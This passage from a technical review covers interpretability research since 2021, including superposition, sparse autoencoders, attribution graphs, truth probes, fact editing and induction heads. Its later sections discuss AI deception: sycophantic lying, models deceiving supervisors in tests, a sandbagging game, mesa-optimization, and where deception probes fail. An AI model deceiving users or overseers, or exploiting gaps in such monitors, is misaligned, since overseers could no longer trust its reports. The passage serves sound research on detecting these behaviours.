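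Other neurons with overlapping meanings make the connection even harder to interpret. Suppose the wheel/female/tree neuron connects to the car/nurse/waterfall neuron with a weight of 2, and another neuron that responds to women connects to the same neuron with a weight of −2. Text about a wheel activates only the wheel/female/tree neuron, so the car/nurse/waterfall neuron receives 2. Text about a woman activates both input neurons, so it receives 2 − 2 = 0. An auditor who looked only at the first weight would report a bias that isn't there. With different weights, the same arrangement could hide a real bias.

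Olah meant bias as a stand-in for safety problems in general, chosen because people could study it in the models of the time.

### How superposition works

Olah's section offers one theory of why a neuron can have several meanings. A network would ideally represent more features than it has neurons. A space with many dimensions has far more directions that are almost at right angles to each other than directions that are exactly at right angles, so the network can use superposition, giving each feature its own direction and spreading it across many neurons.

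Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Let three features have these directions, 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron recovers a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting any negative total to zero. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so the later neurons output exactly 1, 0 and 0, recovering all three features from two neurons without error.

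The error comes when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature is present in 1% of cases, independently of the others, two or more will occur together only about 0.03% of the time, so for rare features this arrangement is worth the occasional error.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training really produces this arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy network squeezes a list of feature values x into a smaller number of neurons h, then tries to recover the list:

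h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the researchers marked as important. With five features and two neurons, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

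The toy model shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training and is more likely when features are rare. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the toy model's features themselves, while nobody has a list of the true features in a real network to check against.

### Unfolding a network with sparse autoencoders

Olah described a network in superposition as a larger network "folded over" itself, and asked whether researchers could unfold it. Sparse autoencoders, which turned up the missing curve detectors, are the main attempt. Written out, one turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which should be zero:

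f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, with their directions held at length 1, which pushes the autoencoder towards reconstructing each input from only a few features. If it worked perfectly on the two-neuron example, then given the activations (0.5, 0.87) it would output a strength of 1 for each of features 1 and 2.

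The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose an input contains a single feature with a strength of 1. The value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder's estimate is 0.9.

A worse problem is that the description with the lowest penalty may not be the one a person would want. Suppose a model has one direction for "American city" and another, at right angles to it, for "New York", and text about New York activates both with a strength of 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature pointing halfway between them would incur only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors giving New York its own feature and leaving the city feature inactive on that text, which researchers call feature absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the result as something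 like a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An auditor who read the label "American cities" would not know about these exceptions.

A related problem is feature splitting, where one concept is split across many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Enlarging the set of features reconstructed the model better but made features like these less general. So there may be no single correct list of features for researchers to converge on, regardless of how sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods on practical tasks.

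### Attribution graphs

Rewriting activations as features shows what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a variant, the transcoder, which imitates what an MLP layer does to its input instead of copying the activations. In their version, features can also write directly to all later layers. The researchers then replaced the MLP layers with these features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

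The resulting replacement model is a poor copy when it runs by itself. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test included only words that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence.

To study one particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes", and reuse the attention patterns of the original model. The copy now gives exactly the original's output, and they can draw an attribution graph that shows how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

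A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight between them. If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.4, they contribute 1.5 and −0.8. Together they push t up by 0.7.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly. Because the graph describes only the copy, the researchers tested this explanation on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

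They also found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for the last word of the second line before it starts writing that line. They saw this in about half the poems they looked at.

These behaviours are much more interesting than choosing between two names, and they were found in a model that people were using. But Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even the successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic gave the same warning about short, simple prompts. For one graph, Ameisen and colleagues calculated that 61% of the influence on the answer traced back through features to the words of the prompt, while the rest came from error nodes.

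None of these figures is equivalent to the 87% in GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure was a share of one preference, averaged over thousands of similar sentences, while each attribution graph explains a single prompt.

The missing parts also matter more in some cases than in others. The most worrying example for an auditor is a request for malware, written with odd capitals and jumbled letters, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and did badly on unusual text, and unforeseen failures are especially likely to involve unusual text.

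Attention is another large gap. Haiku answered "B" when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to words following "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. It took further investigation to find features that seem to mark the correct answer. Olah's section had listed attention as a topic in 2021, under the name "quadratic circuits". The attention between two positions depends on products of features at those positions. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features at each position, so a single head attending from one position to another involves around 55,000 feature pairs.

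Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to explain attention through such pairs and added it to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues point out that attention's work is often spread over many heads, so it usually doesn't reduce to a simple circuit (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

Two more limits are easy to overlook. A graph displays only active features, so it can't show that something happened because a feature was inactive. For example, Haiku may invent an answer when features for a familiar name wrongly suppress its "can't answer" features. The copy may also compute the same output in a different way from the original. When the researchers disturbed both in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

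Olah is an author of all three Anthropic papers, so work from elsewhere is useful here. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Decode and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic. In 2026, other researchers applied the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to a model that takes both images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* applies it to image generators that build up a picture over many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position in one step, so explaining a whole image would take a vast number of graphs.

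Human labour is therefore still a bottleneck, as Olah had feared. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do part of the work by sorting the features into groups with related meanings. The groupings were useful, but the test covered one model and 15 graphs, and the method ignored each feature's position in the network and how the features influenced one another.

### Families and modules since 2021

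The arithmetic features in Ameisen and colleagues' study come closest to the families of neurons Olah hoped for. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Another feature, for numbers ending in 7 and 8, also promotes answers ending in 5. Two digits specify each feature of this kind, and one rule gives the effect of them all, much as in Olah's story.

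This worked because the researchers looked only at features that were active on addition problems. Across the whole replacement model, connections between features were mostly hard to understand. Millions of features share the same space, which creates weights, some of them large, even between features that never occur together. These weights have no effect in practice. Keeping only the connections between features that do occur together helps, but it also discards real connections in which one feature always prevents another from activating.

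*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that harmful generation in large language models depends on a compact set of weights, which researchers can remove. This resembles the story of a small module responsible for social reasoning, except that the search began with a known behaviour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that such methods are powerful when researchers know what they are looking for, but don't account for everything the model contains.

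### Measuring polysemanticity, and whether size reduces it

Olah asked for a way to measure polysemanticity automatically, without human judgement or assumptions about which features exist. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim come fairly close, though they test weights instead of neurons. They set one weight to zero, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is a three-digit number".

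They then test the rule. Suppose the model's error is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 when they remove the weight. If they restore the weight only where the rule applies and the error falls to 2.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. If they restore it only where the rule does not apply and the error falls only to 2.009, those places account for 10%. The weight's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so 80%. They count a weight as interpretable if it scores at least 75% and the rule applies to no more than half the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining what the weight does.

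They ran this on two models trained to have very few connections and two ordinary "dense" models. The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights they sampled.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | New text | Reliably, over ten further texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
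| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the reliable one. In the dense models, most of the apparent explanations were coincidences in the text used to generate them. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for sparse models, 12 to 31%. The method needs no human inspection, but it can count only patterns that a language model proposes and can state as a short rule. It also explains only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

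It is much less clear whether ordinary networks become less polysemantic as they grow. A larger network has more neurons, but it also learns more features. If neurons increase tenfold and features twentyfold, the number of features per neuron doubles. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder for Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, yet its average reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7% compared with 11.5%. This suggests that the more capable model was harder to decompose into features, although reconstruction error doesn't directly measure polysemanticity.

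Olah also asked about training on more varied data. The toy model gives some reason to expect that this would increase polysemanticity, since greater variety makes each feature rarer, and rare features are the ones a network packs together. But this prediction comes from a very small network, and real data differ in many other ways.

### Training networks with few connections

Olah's last question about polysemanticity was whether a different way of training, such as one that makes activations or weights sparser, would reduce it. Researchers have worked on both. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe earlier work in which Elhage and colleagues changed the rule that neurons apply to their inputs. According to them, this raised the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

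Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with sparse weights on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, replacing everything else with average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

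The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

A circuit for counting brackets gave a better test of understanding. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the whole text. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens (words or symbols) give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did close long nested lists with one bracket too few, and so did dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analyzed. Reading the algorithm led them to a failure that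 ordinary tests on short lists would have missed, which is a small, harmless case of what Olah hoped auditors would do.

Olah was willing to count a specially designed model as a milestone, provided it performed as well as a normal one and was as easy to train. Sparse models fall far short of that standard, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and concluded that it would be infeasible to train leading models this way. The team examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret.

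When the researchers made a sparse model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. They suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would take much less work than explaining everything a model does.

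Gao and colleagues found polysemanticity even in these models, though much less than in dense ones. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. They thought wider models might fix this, but also that a little superposition might be fundamentally useful to a network.

Christiano had suspected something like this in 2021. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, he was "a bit skeptical" that polysemanticity was avoidable, and expected neurons in powerful systems to be so polysemantic that the word would stop making sense. He compared such a neuron to a transistor in a computer, which takes part in word processing, games and everything else, so a list of its meanings would be very long and explain nothing. He also admitted that he would have expected existing models to be more polysemantic than they seemed, and that things might stay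 simple for longer than he had thought.

The evidence since then supports some of his doubt. Researchers can greatly reduce polysemanticity in small models if they accept an enormous trade-off, and in Pythia-70m, a dense model that is tiny by current standards, almost no individual weight had a reliable short explanation. But his comparison leaves open the possibility of understanding networks through larger units. People understand computers without assigning a meaning to each transistor because larger units, such as adders and memory cells, have clear functions. Features are an attempt to find such units in networks, and their holes and splits suggest that researchers haven't yet found the right ones.

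### Comparing two models

Some of Olah's other ideas were ways to save work. When programmers change a large program, reviewers usually read only a "diff", a list of the lines that changed. Olah expected many structures in small models to reappear in larger ones, so he asked whether auditors could use a diff for neural networks and check only the new mechanisms.

If a model has 10 million features and only 1% are new, auditors might only have to examine 100,000. But they need to match features between the old and new models correctly, and training the same network twice can put the same feature in different neurons.

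In 2024, Anthropic researchers proposed the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for this job. It learns a shared list of features for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the old model, the feature appears to be new.

The penalty for using features can also make this comparison misleading. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. For the old model, the crosscoder in effect minimises (0.1 − b)² + λb, where b is the strength it assigns to the feature. With λ = 0.2, the best value of b is zero. The feature then seems to exist only in the new model, when it was already present in the old one and became stronger. An auditor would waste time on false differences, and might miss that the old model had the same fault in a weaker form.

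Comparing models has worked best for finding out what additional training was about, as in the work by Minder and colleagues that *AuditBench* cites. That training was narrow, which may leave unusually clear traces. Olah also wanted to compare successive generations of models, which usually differ in size, data and design at once. He wanted the comparison to show which mechanisms had changed, whereas a difference in activations shows only that the new model represents something differently.

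## The five safety questions and the answers found since

Olah's five safety questions, in the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted, concern truth, stored facts, people's mental states, deception and learning from the prompt. They can help auditors, who can't study every part of a large model, decide which parts matter most. Researchers have since made progress on all five, but often by training probes for concepts they had chosen in advance, an approach Olah's requirements discouraged.

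### What controls whether a model says true things

A language model may give a false answer because it never learned the right one. Or it may represent the right answer internally and output a different one, which is much more worrying. An auditor could tell these cases apart if they could read from the activations whether the model represents a statement as true.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a signal in Meta's LLaMA-2 language models. To find where it might be, they had a model label the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" TRUE or FALSE. Then they swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. Activations at the end of the sentence strongly affected the label, so they trained their probes there.

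Their simplest probe takes the average activation for true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The further a new activation lies in the direction θ, the more likely the statement is to be true. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

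There is evidence against the worry that the probes only detect likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model ranked "France" as the most probable country, so the likely text is often false for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, and those probes did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements.

They then tested whether the models use the direction by adding θ to the activations for false statements, subtracting it for true ones, and measuring how far the models' labels moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements pass as true and 0.97 for the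 opposite. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified statements about as accurately but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that differ greatly in their influence on the model.

However, the direction for likely text, which was a poor guide to truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. The result also concerns how a model labels a sentence in its prompt, whereas Olah asked what controls the statements it generates.

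### Why truth probes fail on new kinds of statement

Negation shows how a probe can look excellent and still measure the wrong thing. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let a be 1 if the city and country in the statement belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose a probe gives each statement the score

p × t + q × a

In a plain statement such as "Paris is in France", a always equals t, so the score is (p + q) × t, and the probe works perfectly whether it has learned truth, association or a mixture. In a negated statement, a equals −t, so the score is (p − q) × t. If q is larger than p, the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity, and it improved Marks and Tegmark's probes.

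*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this reversal in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on statements of that kind but scored about 0 on their negations. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

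Probes did worse on harder statements, even in late layers. One dataset had statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, and another had similar statements with five cities. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did carry some information about their truth that the first probe did not detect. The truth direction also depended on wording. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement gave a direction almost at right angles to the one without the question.

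Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which the probes were supposed to classify as true. The probes therefore detect something closer to "correct in this context" than to truth about the world.

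Ying and colleagues also found a direction that tracked truth across all the kinds of statement they tested. Pushing the model's activations along it made the answers slightly worse, while directions specific to one kind of truth did more to raise the model's confidence in correct answers. When it answers, the model may therefore not rely on the signal that is easiest to read across all kinds of statement, and Olah's question about control is still open.

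### Where a model stores its facts

Olah thought it might be useful to get at a model's knowledge without having to rely on the model to be truthful. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, whose funders included Open Philanthropy, asked where GPT-2 XL stores simple facts. This model has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

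1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at a chosen word and layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the answer. For example, if the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the restored run, that activation has an effect of 0.3.

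Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

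They tested this by writing false facts into a single MLP layer. They treated one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject's name, the layer produces a pattern of activations k, the key, and multiplying it by W gives a value, which holds what the model has learned about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first averaged the key over 50 short random texts that ended in the name. They then searched for a value v that made the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally, they replaced W with

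Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This makes the key k produce exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so including it directs the change away from patterns that many other subjects share.

A small example without C shows why that matters. Suppose the key (1, 0) gives the value (2, 0) and the researchers want it to give (0, 3). The edit must then add (−2, 3) to the output for this key. A subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its value stays the same. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps by 0.6, so its value changes by (−1.2, 1.8), and the model may start placing that landmark in Paris too.

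In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. The researchers also tested similar subjects that the edit should not have affected. The model favored the correct answer on 75.4% of these prompts, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. The edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a second edit before it will name the Space Needle as a landmark of Paris.

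### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored

If causal tracing had found the right place, as these edits seemed to confirm, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates the particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no relationship between the tracing results and the success of the edits. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

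This comparison has a weakness. The edits succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Although much of the variation was still unexplained, tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points.

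Their suggested explanation is that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If layer 16 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that adds 9 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without touching layer 16. The original fact may still be there, which is a problem for anyone who edits a model to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers also can't confirm where a behaviour comes from just by changing it.

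Causal tracing doesn't yet give Olah what he wanted either. It measures the probability of an answer the researcher already has, so it can locate "Seattle" but can't reveal a fact the auditors don't know. A truth probe comes a little closer, since it can assess a statement whose truth is unknown, but someone has to think of the statement first. Both editing studies also used only short factual prompts.

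### How a model keeps track of what people believe

Olah asked how much a model represents the emotions and beliefs of the people in a conversation. A model needs something like this both to explain things well and to manipulate people.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models track characters' beliefs in short stories, mainly using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains. If neither character can see the other's actions, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains.

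They proposed that the model works like a cloakroom, where one half of a ticket stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other half:

1. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it brings copies of their marks to the end of the text. Attention matches these with the stored marks and retrieves "second drink".
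4. The model uses "second drink" in the same way to fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last step, they wrote another story in which Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is now the first drink. They copied activations from the end of this prompt into the end of the original one. When they copied a layer after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then it had already fetched the word. When they copied a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what the theory predicts. The copied activations represented "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

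This is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because few other explanations would predict "beer". Prakash and colleagues found a similar mechanism in two other models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They also found that when Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another mark for who can see whom and uses it to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows.

All 80 stories were ones the model answered correctly, so the account doesn't explain its mistakes. The researchers also wrote down the algorithm before looking for activations that matched it. Their experiments could have shown that they were wrong, but this approach depends on someone thinking of the right algorithm. "Belief" here means little more than a record of who did or saw what. Olah had also asked about emotions and about the participants in a dialogue, and a user's beliefs are rarely as clear as Carla's.

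### What counts as deliberate deception

Olah said that part of the challenge was to define deception exactly, and he suggested two definitions. In the first, the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. In the second, which he called stronger, the model represents another participant in the dialogue and aims to persuade them of a falsehood. The two definitions classify some ordinary cases differently.

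| What the model does | Represents its statement as false | Aims to persuade someone of a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a common myth that it learned as fact | No | No |
| Plays a liar in a game at the user's request | Yes | No, because the user knows it is a game |
| Agrees with a user's wrong answer to win approval | Yes, if it still represents the answer as wrong | Unclear, because the user already believes it |
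| Sells a damaged car by mentioning only its good points, all true | No | Yes |
| Tells the buyer that the car has never crashed, though its records show a crash | Yes | Yes |

The first definition counts harmless role-play as deception and misses a seller who misleads with true statements. The second handles both cases better, but to apply it, an auditor would need to find what the model represents about the listener and show that the model chose its words to change what the listener believes. The study of Bob and Carla covers only part of the first task.

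Role-play is harder to judge when a model hasn't been asked to do it. In an artificial test, a model might deceive its supervisors because the scenario resembles a story about a deceptive AI. Open Philanthropy (2025) later invited proposals to measure whether models in such cases are "just role-playing".

Marks and Tegmark warned that their probes might detect whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, because they had used only uncontroversial statements. Suppose a model represents a popular myth as false but repeats it to agree with a user who believes it. A probe for common belief would give the myth a high score, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was being honest.

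### How well probes detect deception

Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on two kinds of statement from the difficult middle of the table. For the first, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

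Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these tests. In the second test, a probe that followed the facts should have scored near 0 and one that followed the user's expectations near 1, so these probes followed neither. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret, because a person who hears that someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with them may honestly change their mind, and a model may do something similar. If the model no longer represents its first answer as right, then by Olah's first definition it isn't lying, and the probe should not react.

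Later training seems to increase the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the version trained to be a chat assistant. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar split in Gemma-3. Pushing the model's activations along a truthful direction made it more accurate but no less likely to give in to users. Pushing them along a sycophancy direction had the opposite pattern of effects.

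Ying and colleagues could explain most of the failures by comparing the directions of the probes. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension of the activations alike, even those that hardly vary. They weighted the dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For example, the probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.6, which suggests they disagree. But if the variance is 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, their weighted similarity is 96/104, or about 0.92, and they nearly always agree on real data. Weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. An auditor can't use it as a warning about a new kind of lie, however, because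 calculating it requires a probe already trained on examples of that lie.

When they trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on all of them, which is encouraging for lies that someone has thought to include. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found little benefit in looking for a universal detector. In an analysis of 2,000 deception probes, the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. The paper recommends that organisations match their probes to the threats they expect. This is sensible advice for known problems, but it does not help with Olah's unknown ones.

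An auditor also can't tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms to expect. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and one answer in 10,000 is a lie. In a million answers, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. An alarm could still help people choose which conversations to read, but it would be poor evidence that a particular answer was a lie. The false alarms in the sandbagging game came from a handful of models, and a company monitoring millions of conversations would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

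### Learning from the prompt and the fear of a hidden search

If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, a language model will often translate the next word, even though its weights haven't changed. Olah called this in-context meta-learning, and most researchers now call it in-context learning. He worried that the explanation might be mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that itself searches for actions that serve some goal. Such a model might pursue a goal its developers never intended, like the booking system that kept choosing the cheapest ticket.

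Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed a much simpler mechanism for most in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a document mentions "Priya Raman" and later contains "Priya" again:

1. In an earlier layer, another head has copied information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Raman" therefore carries the information that "Priya" came just before.
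2. At the second "Priya", the induction head attends to the position that carries this information, and raises the probability of "Raman".

The same rule works for any pair of words, including random words that never occurred together in training. The rule needs two heads in different layers, so models with only one layer don't develop it.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this ability improved abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers altered a model's design so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement shifted to that point too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

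This is strong evidence for small models with only attention layers. For large models, Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible. They argued that induction heads in large models also complete looser patterns, matching words that are similar rather than identical, but this is harder to establish than literal copying.

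Later studies explain the sudden change in more detail, at least in simple settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers reached 99.99% accuracy after their error dropped abruptly, at the same time as induction heads formed. Disconnecting the first layer's heads from the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the second layer's heads performed the final step. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that training can change the weights of a simplified transformer in only 19 independent ways, and observed that three of these account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. Olah had also asked what happens inside models when an ability appears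 suddenly. In this rare case, researchers can partly predict when the ability will appear.

Induction heads also fit Olah's requirements better than the truth probes do. Researchers found them while working out what the weights of two-layer models did, and had not set out to look for a copying mechanism.

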